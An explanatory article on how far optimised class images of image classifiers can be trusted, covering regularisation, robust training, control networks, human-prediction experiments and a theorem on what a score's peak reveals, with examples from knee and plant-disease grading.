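The readability of a network's class images can be a poor guide to its accuracy. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) compared two single-layer networks that classify handwritten digits. In such a network, each class has one weight template that can be displayed as a picture. The network with ordinary training reached 92.50% accuracy, but its templates were hard to read. The other was trained with an objective that aligns each template with the centre of its class. It reached 92.49%, and its templates looked like the digits, with weights of almost exactly zero around the edges.

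An incoherent image from a deep network can have several causes, which call for different responses. Each row of the table gives a test and the result that would point to one cause.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little regularisation | Keep the weights and repeat the optimisation with other regularisers | Structures of the class appear, but not when the weights are random |
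| Several distinct appearances | Sort the real images of the class into groups and make one image per group | The separate images are coherent and differ from one another |
| Reliance on texture | Cut real test images into tiles and shuffle the tiles | Accuracy hardly falls |
| Reliance on patterns people cannot see | Filter real test images so lightly that people barely notice | Accuracy falls sharply |
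| Overlap with another class | Compute the image's scores for all classes, then maximise the difference between the two highest | Two classes score high on the first image, and the second image is clearer |
| Feature never learned | Add the feature to real images, or remove it, and change nothing else | The class score hardly moves |

Several causes can apply at once, and the tests have weaknesses. For example, shuffling tiles creates artificial edges, which might explain a drop in accuracy even if the lost shapes don't. But together the tests narrow down the possible causes far better than further study of the class image.

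When an image is incoherent, the first cause to rule out is too little regularisation, because testing for it requires no new data. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used versions of CLIP, a type of network trained to match pictures with captions. When they changed pixels directly to match a caption, they got static. Adding random shifts and noise, and using three networks at once, produced some structure. They then built the image as a sum of layers, ranging from a single pixel stretched over the whole picture to the full 224 by 224, and optimised all the layers together. This produced coherent pictures of volcanoes and winter streets after 100 steps. The networks' weights had not changed, so the static was little evidence of what they had learned. Fort and Whitaker also found that some versions of CLIP produced particularly bad pictures, for reasons they could not identify.

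The fault can also lie in the gradient. In many networks, units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, and the gradient stops at every unit that outputs zero. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, let a weakened signal through these units, but only in the backward pass, so the network's predictions stay the same. Starting from photographs without ostriches, they took ten steps towards "ostrich" in an ordinary ResNet50 and got recognisable necks, eyes and beaks. Ten steps along the ordinary gradient gave mostly noise. However, the altered signal is no longer the exact direction in which the score rises fastest, so a pattern made this way is less direct evidence about the score and needs a check that the score did rise.

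If a class has several distinct appearances, its image can be a jumble even when the classifier has learned each appearance well. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of dogs, which a classifier should recognise both from a close-up of the face and from the whole body in profile. A single image may combine parts of both views. Making one image for each group of similar training photographs can separate the views, but if the process starts from real images, parts of the result may be left over from them.

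Static that remains under every reasonable regulariser may be a pattern that helps to predict the label although people can't see it, or a meaningless flaw in one network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) finds that both contribute to networks' vulnerability to small changes to their inputs. One way to tell them apart is to give the incoherent image to other networks trained separately for the same task. If most of them also assign it to the target class, the pattern is probably in the data, and if none do, it is probably a flaw in the first network.

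Overlap between classes is not necessarily a fault. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) measures how far each pair of classes relies on the same internal features. It studies networks trained to resist small alterations to their input. These networks became less resistant late in training, and the paper identifies the loss of shared features as a key reason. Neighbouring severity grades share most of their visible signs, so their class images should look alike. A reader who expects five distinct pictures may mistake this similarity for failure.

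A class image cannot show a feature that the network never learned. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras, then changed photographs of horses to raise the "zebra" score, expecting stripes to appear. With one classifier, the horses did not turn into zebras because it had relied on the backgrounds rather than on stripes. Telling only two animals apart was so easy that the network could do it without stripes. Santurkar and colleagues suggest training on richer and harder data, which is a very different response from adjusting the regulariser.

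### Abstract images from an accurate plant-disease network

Toda and Okura (2019), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Diagnose Plant Disease*, trained a network on 54,306 photographs of single leaves, with 38 labels covering 14 crops, 26 diseases and healthy leaves. The network classified 97.15% of the test photographs correctly. They then made images that maximised individual units inside the network, at several depths. The method is the same as for class images, although these are not class images in the strict sense.

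Even in the deep layers, the images stayed abstract. They were soft patterns without edges, in a few colours, mostly green, yellow and brown, with some pink and blue. Toda and Okura used the same method on a network of almost identical design, trained on ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes. That network's images had much more complex shapes, and some looked like objects. Since the method and the type of network can produce complex images, the most likely reason for the difference is the data.

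Their explanation is that colour and texture identify leaf diseases, while the lesions have no fixed shape or size. If that is right, a good classifier should produce a blurry brown patch with a yellow rim rather than a recognisable leaf. To check this, they calculated how much each unit in the last layer before the class scores contributed to the score for early blight, a tomato disease that causes dark spots surrounded by yellowing. The images for the six most important units showed yellow and green with brown areas, along with smooth purple and blue textures. The same units raised the scores of two diseases that look similar, bacterial spot and target spot, but contributed little or negatively to the scores of two conditions with hardly any yellowing.

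The purple and blue are less reassuring. Toda and Okura attribute them to the plain backgrounds of the photographs, and the units that produced these colours were among the most important for the diagnosis. Their heat maps for misclassified leaves tended to mark the background and the outline of the leaf. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the background may have helped the network reach its 97.15% accuracy. The abstract images are consistent with a network that learned only lesion colours or one that also learned background colours. Replacing the backgrounds in the test photographs would help show how much each contributed.

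Toda and Okura also removed the deepest layers, retrained the final classification step and still got 97.14%, with about a quarter of the original parameters. This suggests that the task didn't need those layers, which usually respond to whole objects in networks trained on ordinary photographs.

### Coherent images from adversarially trained networks

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to minimise the average error L on the training images. In adversarial training, an attacking program first alters each image *x*, within a small limit ε, in whatever way makes the error largest. Training then minimises the error on the altered images:

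min_θ average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_θ(x + δ, y) ]

Here *y* is the correct label and δ is the alteration. A network trained this way is called robust.

A linear class score shows how adversarial training changes what the network learns. Suppose two features each add 5 to the correct class's score. The first is a clear shape of 100 pixels, each with weight 0.1 and brightness 0.5. The second is a faint pattern over 100,000 pixel values, each with weight 0.01 and strength 0.005. An attacker who can change every value by 0.01 can lower the first contribution by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, to 4.9, and the second by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10, to −5. Ordinary training does not favour the first feature, but in adversarial training the second counts against the correct class. The features that remain tend to be strong enough for people to see.

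Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained some ResNet-50 networks normally and others adversarially. They then optimised images to maximise the activation of single units in the layer before the class scores, without any regulariser. The images from the normally trained networks looked meaningless and often hardly differed from the starting image, while those from the adversarially trained networks showed recognisable features. Each unit in the adversarially trained networks produced the same kind of feature from different starting images, including noise, and that feature also appeared in the real test images that activated the unit most.

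Santurkar and colleagues did the same with whole classes. Simply maximising the class score of a robust ResNet-50 gave realistic pictures for many of 1,000 classes. The starting images helped somewhat. They were random draws with the average and pixel correlations of the real images in the class, so they already had typical colours and a rough layout. The robust network was only 45% accurate. Ordinary networks of the same type are far more accurate, but without regularisation their images look like static. Coherence therefore does not measure how well a network has learned its classes.

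Methods other than adversarial training can also produce this effect. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) made a classifier robust by averaging its output over many noisy copies of the input, and also got recognisable images. Strong noise tended to produce one coherent object, and weak noise scattered parts of it. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers*, argue that training produces recognisable images if it places the boundary between classes well and makes the output change smoothly from one image to the next. Their evidence is a visual comparison of images rather than a measurement.

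Ordinary training constrains the gradients much less. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that someone can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its accuracy. A class image is the sum of many gradient steps, so two classifiers with identical accuracy could give completely different class images. This is the strongest reason not to read an incoherent image as failed learning. Experiments by Fort and Whitaker and by Satkiewicz and colleagues also support this reading, because they left the weights unchanged and used a different method to bring out recognisable features that were already there.

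*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that straightforward optimisation produces more interpretable images with robust versions of CLIP than with ordinary ones. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) compared robust and standard networks that predicted brain responses to images equally well. Optimising a photograph for a brain region that responds to faces produced changes people could interpret only with the robust networks, which made the photograph more or less face-like. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) tested photographs that had been changed as much as possible while a network's output stayed nearly the same. People recognised the results more easily when the network was robust, but this advantage shrank when the changes targeted deeper layers.

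Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested 18 networks that sort tiny photographs into ten classes. For each class, they started from random noise and adjusted the image to raise the class's log probability until the probability passed 0.9. A standard network with 94.78% accuracy produced static for every class. A network that still classified 43% of test images correctly under attack produced nothing recognisable either. The most robust network, at 71%, produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, but its images for the other classes were unclear. Robust training therefore makes coherent images more likely but does not guarantee them, and results can vary between classes within one network.

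Salvatore and colleagues also offer a geometrical explanation. The images that the standard network confidently assigned to a class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of a class varied in about 10. There are so many unrecognisable images of this kind that a search from noise reaches one almost immediately. Their procedure may make the images look worse than necessary, because it stops as soon as the network reaches high confidence. Santurkar and colleagues continued past that point and started much closer to real photographs.

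Coherent images from a robust network don't show that it classifies images the way people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four robust classifiers labelled differently. One might label a picture a lion and the other a container ship, both with high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, but each classifier's label matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is no better than chance.

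The pictures were designed to cause disagreement, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary photographs. But the design did not force the result. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier matched the simulated people about 86% of the time. On the same pictures, 17 other robust classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between two people. A classifier can thus produce a good image of a lion and still confidently label a picture a lion when most people see a ship.

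### Two control networks

Both controls come from research on heat maps. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes one that compares the trained network with a copy whose weights are random, and another that compares it with a copy trained on the same images with shuffled labels. For class images, the researcher would use the same starting images, regularisers and number of steps on each copy as on the trained network.

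A classifier with random weights should produce images that look like static or, under stronger regularisation, smooth blotches and grids. The images should contain no class-specific features, and a new set of random weights should give different patterns. If a recognisable knee appears, it came from the starting image or the regulariser. This check would catch the mistake of starting from the average of thousands of aligned knee X-rays.

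Sharpness and natural-looking texture are poor evidence of learning, because images made with an untrained network can have both. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) reconstructed photographs from the internal activations of an untrained network and got better results than with a trained network of the same design. The untrained network also produced convincing textures. In both tasks a real image supplied the content. A class score from random weights cannot supply it, so a class visualisation from an untrained network should still lack recognisable objects. Agreement between networks isn't sufficient evidence of learning either, since *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that untrained networks share far more structure with one another than expected by chance.

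A researcher can also randomise the network in stages, from the last layer backwards, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) did for heat maps. Randomising only the last layer keeps the learned features but scrambles which class each one supports. The class images might then still contain eyes or bone edges, but in combinations that fit no class. Researchers who use a program to rate coherence should run it on the controls too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic scores for how well a language model's features can be explained were similar for trained and randomised networks.

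The shuffled-label copy is a harder comparison because it learns something. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard networks can fit random labels perfectly by memorising the training images, without changing the training settings. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which used the control for heat maps, trained its networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled training labels. A researcher should do the same, since a barely trained copy would only repeat the random-weight control.

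*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) found that the first layer of a network trained on random labels still adapts to the main patterns of variation in the images, while later layers specialise in the labels. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) tested whether networks treat fragments of an outline as a whole shape, as people do. The effect was weaker in networks trained on shuffled labels but did not disappear.

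Neither study made class images, but their findings suggest that images from a copy of a knee classifier trained on shuffled labels should contain edges, bone-like textures and perhaps fragments of individual training X-rays. The "grade 4" image should show no more narrowing than the "grade 0" image, except by chance, and training on another shuffle should change which fragments appear in each class's image. If the real classifier's grade 4 images consistently show a narrow gap and those from several shuffled-label copies do not, the narrow gap depends on the relation between images and labels.

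The shuffled copies also help to estimate the likelihood ratio. If readers who don't know which network made each image find a narrow gap in 2 of 20 images from shuffled copies, 10% is a reasonable estimate of how often they would find one when the network has not learned the feature. Estimating how often they would find it when the network has learned the feature requires a network known to have done so. One way is to add an artificial mark to the training images of one class, confirm that the classifier relies on it, and count how often it appears in the class images. Using a mark the size of a microaneurysm would also test whether the recipe can reveal signs that small.

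Neither control separates an intended feature from a shortcut, because shuffling breaks the label's connection with both. In the pneumonia X-rays, full shuffling would remove both the labels' link to the lungs and the difference in disease rates between the two hospital systems. Shuffling only within each system would break the link to the lungs but keep the difference in rates. Any structure that then appears in the "pneumonia" images of both the real network and the copy trained on shuffled labels probably reflects the hospital rather than the disease.

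## How far these images can be trusted

Someone who sees a narrow gap in the class image for severe arthritis will probably expect the classifier to give real knees with a narrow gap a high score for "severe". Researchers have tested such expectations by showing people optimised images and asking them to predict how a network responds to real photographs. Most of these experiments used images optimised for units inside a network instead of for class scores. The optimisation works the same way, but the participants had no class name to guide them, so the results apply only roughly to class images.

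### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested units in Inception-V1, an older Google classifier. In the main version of the task, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it as little as possible. The references were either synthetic images, made with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, or real photographs. Beside them were two new photographs, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant had to pick the one that strongly activated the unit, and was then told whether the choice was correct. A participant who guessed would be right half the time.

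Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second. In the first, people who saw no reference images did little better than chance. The table gives the share of correct choices in the other conditions.

| Reference images | Synthetic | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak (first experiment) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak (second experiment) | 72% | 91% |
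| One strong, no weak (second experiment) | about 65% | 73% |

The synthetic images helped, but real photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, helped more. People also answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with the photographs. The first two rows describe the same comparison, but their results for synthetic images differ by ten points, which is more than the margins of error (about four points each), so 82% is not a stable figure. The last row is closest to what readers ordinarily see, since articles often print a single optimised image per unit or class.

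Neither the participants' inexperience nor the choice of units explains why the synthetic images helped less than real ones. People with experience of such networks did no better than laypeople. Units that Olah and colleagues had picked out as easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones, a difference that could be chance. Another objection is that real reference images have an unfair advantage when the test images are also real. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people want explanations of what a network does with real images.

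### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Asking people which of two photographs activates a unit more doesn't test the claim that optimised images isolate the causes of its response, because people can succeed by matching anything that tends to accompany the cause. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore tested the claim by altering the photographs. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. They placed one square where it lowered the unit's activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more.

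Five groups of 50 online participants took part. One group saw synthetic references, one saw real photographs, one saw a mixture of the two, and one saw real photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The fifth group saw no references and still chose correctly 60% of the time, probably because a square over the main object usually matters more than one over the background. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered would have been correct 63% of the time. Participants who saw synthetic references were correct 67% or 68% of the time (the article gives both figures), and those who saw the other three kinds of reference were correct 66% to 67% of the time.

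Participants did better with any of the four kinds of reference image than with none, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no significant difference between the four. If optimised images isolated causes much better than photographs do, this task should have shown a difference. Seeing both kinds together, as researchers often do, was no better than seeing either kind alone. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

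The task itself may partly explain these results. A square of fixed size can't exactly cover the feature that matters, and in some pairs the two squares had similar effects, which makes the choice hard for anyone. People generally did better when the effects differed more. Accuracy also varied greatly between units. It was close to chance or just above it for most, but a few were easy, such as one that apparently responded to yellow and black.

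### Other networks and harder choices

Later results suggest that the advantage of real photographs over synthetic images is not peculiar to Inception-V1. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the two-photograph task to more than 1,900 people, using 767 units from nine networks. Real reference images helped people more than synthetic ones for all nine networks. Synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped significantly more than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, so the clearer images that such networks produce do carry some usable information, but real photographs still helped much more.

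For two of the networks, the researchers then made the choice slightly harder by replacing the most extreme photographs in the collection with ones around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. These still activate the unit more than almost all other photographs do, yet people's accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic references and also dropped sharply with real ones. An optimised image may therefore help people recognise little beyond the most extreme cases. Few patients are extreme cases, and the hardest grading decisions concern knees and eyes near the boundary between two grades.

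Even the scores on the easier task are probably too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated it with real photographs, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. People can apparently use the weakly activating references to rule out the wrong candidate. If those references all show a plain sky, for example, the candidate with the sky is probably wrong. Borowski's no-reference condition could not reveal this, because it removed the weak references as well. If the baseline for Inception-V1 is also near 60%, a score of 72% is about 12 points above it, not 22.

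Colin and colleagues also found that people's confidence is a poor guide to how well they understand a feature. In their tests, participants saw an optimised image, real photographs and heat maps for a feature, then either clicked on where it appeared in a new photograph or described it in words. They tested six networks, and participants were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, which learned without labels. But participants were worst at locating that network's features, by a narrow margin, and their descriptions of them agreed the least. Because participants saw all three kinds of explanation together, it isn't clear how much the optimised images contributed to these results.

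Most of these results concern the 2017 recipe or close relatives of it, and a better recipe can make a difference. In the test by Fel and colleagues, MACO images helped people predict class scores, while images from the older recipe did not. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports a further gain in readability. In one of its tasks, 58 people described class images without knowing the class, and their descriptions came much closer to the class name with the new method than with older ones. But this task measures whether people can tell what an image depicts. Someone who recognises a dog in a class image may still be unable to predict which photographs of dogs the network will get wrong.

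### Does a class image activate the same units as real images?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and a poor result may be due to the participants or the task. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues describe a check that needs no participants. If a class image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do when the network computes the "cat" score. Otherwise the network is producing the image's high score in a different way.

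For each layer, the researchers recorded the activations that an image produced and compared them with those from another image by rank correlation. This measures how similarly two images order the units from least to most active. It is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Two comparisons between real images set the ends of a scale:

similarity = (v − d) / (s − d)

Here *s* is the average correlation between real images of the same class, *d* the average between real images of different classes, and *v* the average between a class image and real images of its class. A similarity of 1 means the class image for cats resembles real cat images as much as they resemble one another. A similarity of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does. If *s* were 0.5, *d* 0.3 and *v* 0.32, the similarity would be 0.1.

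Geirhos and colleagues applied this to Inception-V1, using ten randomly chosen classes and ten class images for each. Similarity stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of correlation showed the same pattern. The low values are a concern because they extend to middle layers that, by Olah and colleagues' own account, respond to parts of objects. In the first few layers alone they would matter little, since a class image can have different colours and edges from a photograph and still show the right object. The later rise is only mildly reassuring, because the optimisation directly raises a score in the last layer. Activations close to that layer therefore have to become more like those for the class, whatever happens in earlier layers.

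A low value could mean either that the class image contains the wrong features, or that it contains the right ones along with repeated patterns and odd colours that disturb the earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues describe passing the check with a high value as necessary for trust but not sufficient. An ordinary photograph of a cat, for example, would pass easily without showing which of its features mattered to the classifier.

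*Feature Accentuation* (2024) is a rare example of a paper that reports the check. Its method starts from a real photograph and raises the class score, while a penalty keeps the activations in one of the network's layers close to those of the original. The resulting images resembled real images of the class more closely than the real images resembled one another. Without the penalty, the similarity fell towards that of ordinary class visualisations. But starting from a photograph makes the check much easier to pass, and the method can also mislead in other ways. In one example, the network had detected nothing bus-like in a photograph of an iguana, since "school bus" was among the classes that the photograph counted against most. Yet raising the photograph's "school bus" score changed the picture a great deal, which could lead a reader to think that the network had detected something bus-like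 in the original.

Methods published in 2025 and 2026 do not seem to use the check. Görgün and colleagues compare their images with real ones in several other ways. Their program makes the activations in selected layers follow the same distribution as in real images of the class, so its images should do well on the check almost by design. But anything common in those real images can then enter the class image, including backgrounds that do not affect the score. Görgün and colleagues recognise this danger, and for units inside the network they give more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's response.

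They also ran a simpler check, which any researcher can copy, by giving each class image back to the network that produced it. ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of their images to the intended class, but only 29% of the MACO images and 21% of those made with the 2017 recipe. These figures are hard to reconcile with the results of Fel and colleagues, in which other classifiers recognised most MACO images. Different settings may explain the discrepancy, and if so, a recipe's reputation is little help in judging a particular image.

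The activation check needs some care with severity grades, because neighbouring grades look so alike that *s* and *d* may be almost equal. If *s* were 0.52 and *d* 0.50, an error of 0.01 in *v* would move the result by half the scale. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the two baselines differed by less than 0.01. With grades, a researcher might have to leave out most layers, or use images from distant grades for the lower baseline.

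### What a peak reveals about the rest of a function

The check applies to one recipe at a time, and a better recipe might pass it. Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem that applies to every method that searches for the highest-scoring input. They suppose a reader knows exactly where a function has its highest and lowest values and what those values are, which is more than any real class image provides. They then ask how well the reader can predict the function's value for other inputs.

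If the reader guesses the value halfway between the highest and the lowest, the error can't exceed half the range. According to the theorem, no strategy can guarantee a smaller maximum error for neural networks in general. For any rule the reader follows and any network, there is a network with the same highest and lowest points for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

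To see why, suppose two knee classifiers, A and B, each have a score for "severe" that depends only on how far the joint space has narrowed, from 0 (normal) to 1 (closed). The curves show their scores, and the stars mark the points the curves share.

```
score
 1.0 |            B   B   B   *
     |        B           A
     |    B           A
 0.0 |*   A   A   A
     +-------------------------
      0          0.5          1
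         narrowing of the gap
```

A and B both score lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so the same picture of a closed joint could serve as the class image for either. B is already at its maximum from the halfway point on, but if it rose very slightly after that, the closed joint would be its only peak and the example would hardly change. For a half-narrowed joint, A gives the lowest possible score and B the highest. A reader who guesses 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 in both cases, and any other guess is further off for one of them.

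Curves A and B are both made of straight pieces, and neither falls as the gap narrows, so knowing in advance that a function has either property does not help tell them apart. Knowing that a network learned by minimising its errors does not help either, because each curve would be the best solution for some set of training data.

Stronger knowledge of the function does help. The theorem does not apply to a constant function, because its one value is the whole function, or to a straight line with a single input, because two points determine it. Knowing that a function is convex, meaning that it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, helps only at some points. In the drawing, such a function must lie between 0 and 0.5 at the halfway point, so a guess of 0.25 is wrong by at most 0.25. But at 0.9, close to the peak, it could have any value from 0 to 0.9, so even the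 best guess can be wrong by 0.45. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee an error below a quarter of the range for convex functions.

A known limit on how fast the score can change may also be enough, if the limit is tight. A and B both climb with a slope of 2, so knowing that the slope never exceeds 1 would rule out both and leave only the straight line between the stars. Adversarial training penalises sharp changes near the training images, but it sets no firm limit elsewhere, and the theorem requires one.

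Surprisingly, two linear classifiers with several inputs can share a highest-scoring image and a lowest-scoring image, yet score other images differently. Suppose an image has two pixels, each between 0 and 1. One classifier's score is the first pixel's value, and another's is 1 minus the second pixel's value. Both give their highest score to (1, 0) and their lowest to (0, 1), but the first gives (1, 1) a score of 1 and the second gives it 0. A regulariser can remove this ambiguity, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. With a penalty on the squared pixel values, the class image of the three-pixel classifier described earlier was its own weight template. Someone who knew the classifier was linear could use that image and the score it receives to work out the score for every other input, but nobody can assume that a deep network is linear.

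### How much the theorem takes away

The theorem rules out guarantees but doesn't show that readers are usually wrong. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that it concerns the worst case, and that nobody knows how often ordinary training produces networks like their counterexamples. They add that the counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. This makes the counterexamples hard to dismiss as curiosities, though they may still be rare in practice.

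The standard of success is also strict, since a prediction rule fails if it is badly wrong for a single input, even if it is nearly right for all the others. People who use class images usually want less, such as a reason to suspect that arms raise the "dumbbell" score. An image can be good evidence for that, with a likelihood ratio well above 1, although no theorem guarantees it.

In the human experiments, people who saw synthetic images chose correctly more often than chance, which is consistent with the theorem because a reader can still be right about a particular network. The theorem implies only that the same way of reading would fail on some other network with the same peaks, and that the reader can't tell from the image alone which kind of network they have. How much this matters in practice depends on how common the networks are on which the reading fails.

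Simpler units may also be easier to read. Geirhos and colleagues studied 84 units of Inception-V1 for which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had measured how accurately people could predict the units' responses. They measured how sharply the gradient changed direction during optimisation that started from real photographs. Units whose gradient turned less over the first steps tended to be easier for people to predict (a correlation of −0.36 between turning and accuracy). However, accuracy was unrelated to how far the whole optimisation path strayed from a straight line. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

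Readers can usually look beyond the peak by also giving the classifier real images. In the drawing, a few X-rays of half-narrowed joints would be enough to distinguish A from B, because they cover the middle of the range. Adding only the highest-scoring real images would not be enough in theory, since two functions can agree at several peaks and still differ nearby.

### Exploratory and confirmatory use

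Geirhos and colleagues call class images useful for exploratory work, where people are looking for ideas about what a network might have learned. They advise against confirmatory use, such as treating an image as proof that an idea is correct, and recommend always looking at real examples alongside the optimised images. The occlusion experiment suggests that combining the two may not improve predictions by much, but real examples can still reveal a wrong reading, as they did with the unit that seemed to detect dogs' heads but responded to fur.

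A class image that looks right is riskier to accept without a test than one that looks suspicious. Suppose the class image for "collapsed lung" contains something like a tube. In exploratory use, the researcher then compares the classifier's scores for collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain. If the scores are the same, the suspicion was wrong and the researcher has lost an afternoon. Now suppose the image shows a convincing lung edge and no tube. In confirmatory use, the researcher concludes that the classifier ignores drains and skips the comparison. If that conclusion is wrong, nothing later in the process is likely to reveal it, and the classifier may miss patients with collapsed lungs who have not yet received a drain.

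The distinction matters even more when the network comes from someone else, because they could have altered it to produce misleading visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues showed that this can be done while barely changing the network's accuracy (from 69.1% to 68.7% in one case).

People choosing which image to show may also, without noticing, pick the one that confirms what they expected. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes images optimised for a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain region that responds to faces, the run with the highest predicted activity did not clearly produce the most face-like image. The researchers recommend choosing representative images by eye from several runs. That is reasonable here because other evidence has already established what the region responds to. When a classifier's features are unknown,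 it is safer to fix the number of runs in advance, show the image from every run, and ask people who don't know the class to describe what they see.

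## What maximising one grade's score does when classes are ordered

A row of class images, one per severity grade, can look like the course of a disease for reasons unrelated to the disease. The network's output layer and the researcher's choice of objective determine much of what the row can show. A small artificial example shows this. A short calculation gives the best possible classifier for the example, so noise, poor training and shortcuts cannot explain the results.

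### Five grades on one line

Suppose each image has a severity score *s*, such as the amount of narrowing in a knee joint, and the network computes it from the pixels without error. The five grades, 0 to 4, are equally common. Within grade *k*, severity is normally distributed with mean *k* and variance 1, so neighbouring grades overlap heavily.

The density of *s* in grade *k* is proportional to exp(−(s − k)²/2), and the probability of grade *k* is this density divided by the sum of all five. That is the softmax function applied to the scores −(s − k)²/2. Multiplying out the square gives

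−(s − k)²/2 = −s²/2 + ks − k²/2

The term −s²/2 is the same for every grade, so it cancels in the softmax function. The ideal class scores are therefore

z_k = ks − k²/2

The scores for grades 0 to 4 are 0, s − 0.5, 2s − 2, 3s − 4.5 and 4s − 8. No classifier can give better probabilities than the ones these scores produce.

The score for grade 0 is the same for every image, so it has no gradient and maximising it leaves the starting image unchanged. The other four scores rise without limit as *s* increases, so the images for grades 1 to 4 all drift towards extreme severity. The image for grade 1 soon stops representing grade 1. At *s* = 6, its score for grade 1 is still rising, even though the network gives grade 1 a probability of about 1 in 40,000 and grade 4 a probability of 0.92.

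A researcher might not notice, because the row can look right. Say the program adjusts *s* directly, starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1. After ten steps, the images for grades 0 to 4 are at *s* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a perfect progression. After 40 steps they are at 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, so the grade 1 image is the same as the grade 4 image was after ten. With a penalty of 0.5λ*s*², *s* settles at *k*/λ, so the penalty's weight determines how quickly the disease appears to progress from grade to grade. Adam, with its adaptive steps, would move grades 1 to 4 at the same speed and produce four identical images.

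### The arbitrary part that all the scores share

Subtracting 2s from all five scores leaves every prediction unchanged, because the softmax function depends only on differences between scores. But the slopes change from 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The score for grade 2 is now flat, and maximising the score for grade 1 moves the image towards extreme health. Subtracting s²/2 from the original scores instead restores −(s − k)²/2, which peaks at s = k. The table shows where optimisation without a penalty ends up.

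| Grade | Score z_k | z_k − 2s | z_k − s²/2 | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stays at the start | extreme health | 0 | extreme health |
| 1 | extreme severity | extreme health | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | extreme severity | stays at the start | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | extreme severity | extreme severity | 3 | 3.17 |
| 4 | extreme severity | extreme severity | 4 | extreme severity |

The three score columns belong to classifiers that make the same prediction for every image, so no amount of testing their predictions can show which row of score images a network will produce.

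In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) explain that a classifier's gradients can be arbitrary because adding the same function of the image to every class score changes the gradients but not the predictions or the training error. They conclude that individual class scores are "meaningless on their own", which undercuts the usual case for maximising them. *Feature Visualization* describes a class score as the evidence for its class, but in the example only the difference between two scores is evidence about the grade. The *Feature Visualization* page in the documentation for the software library Xplique still recommends removing the softmax function before making class images.

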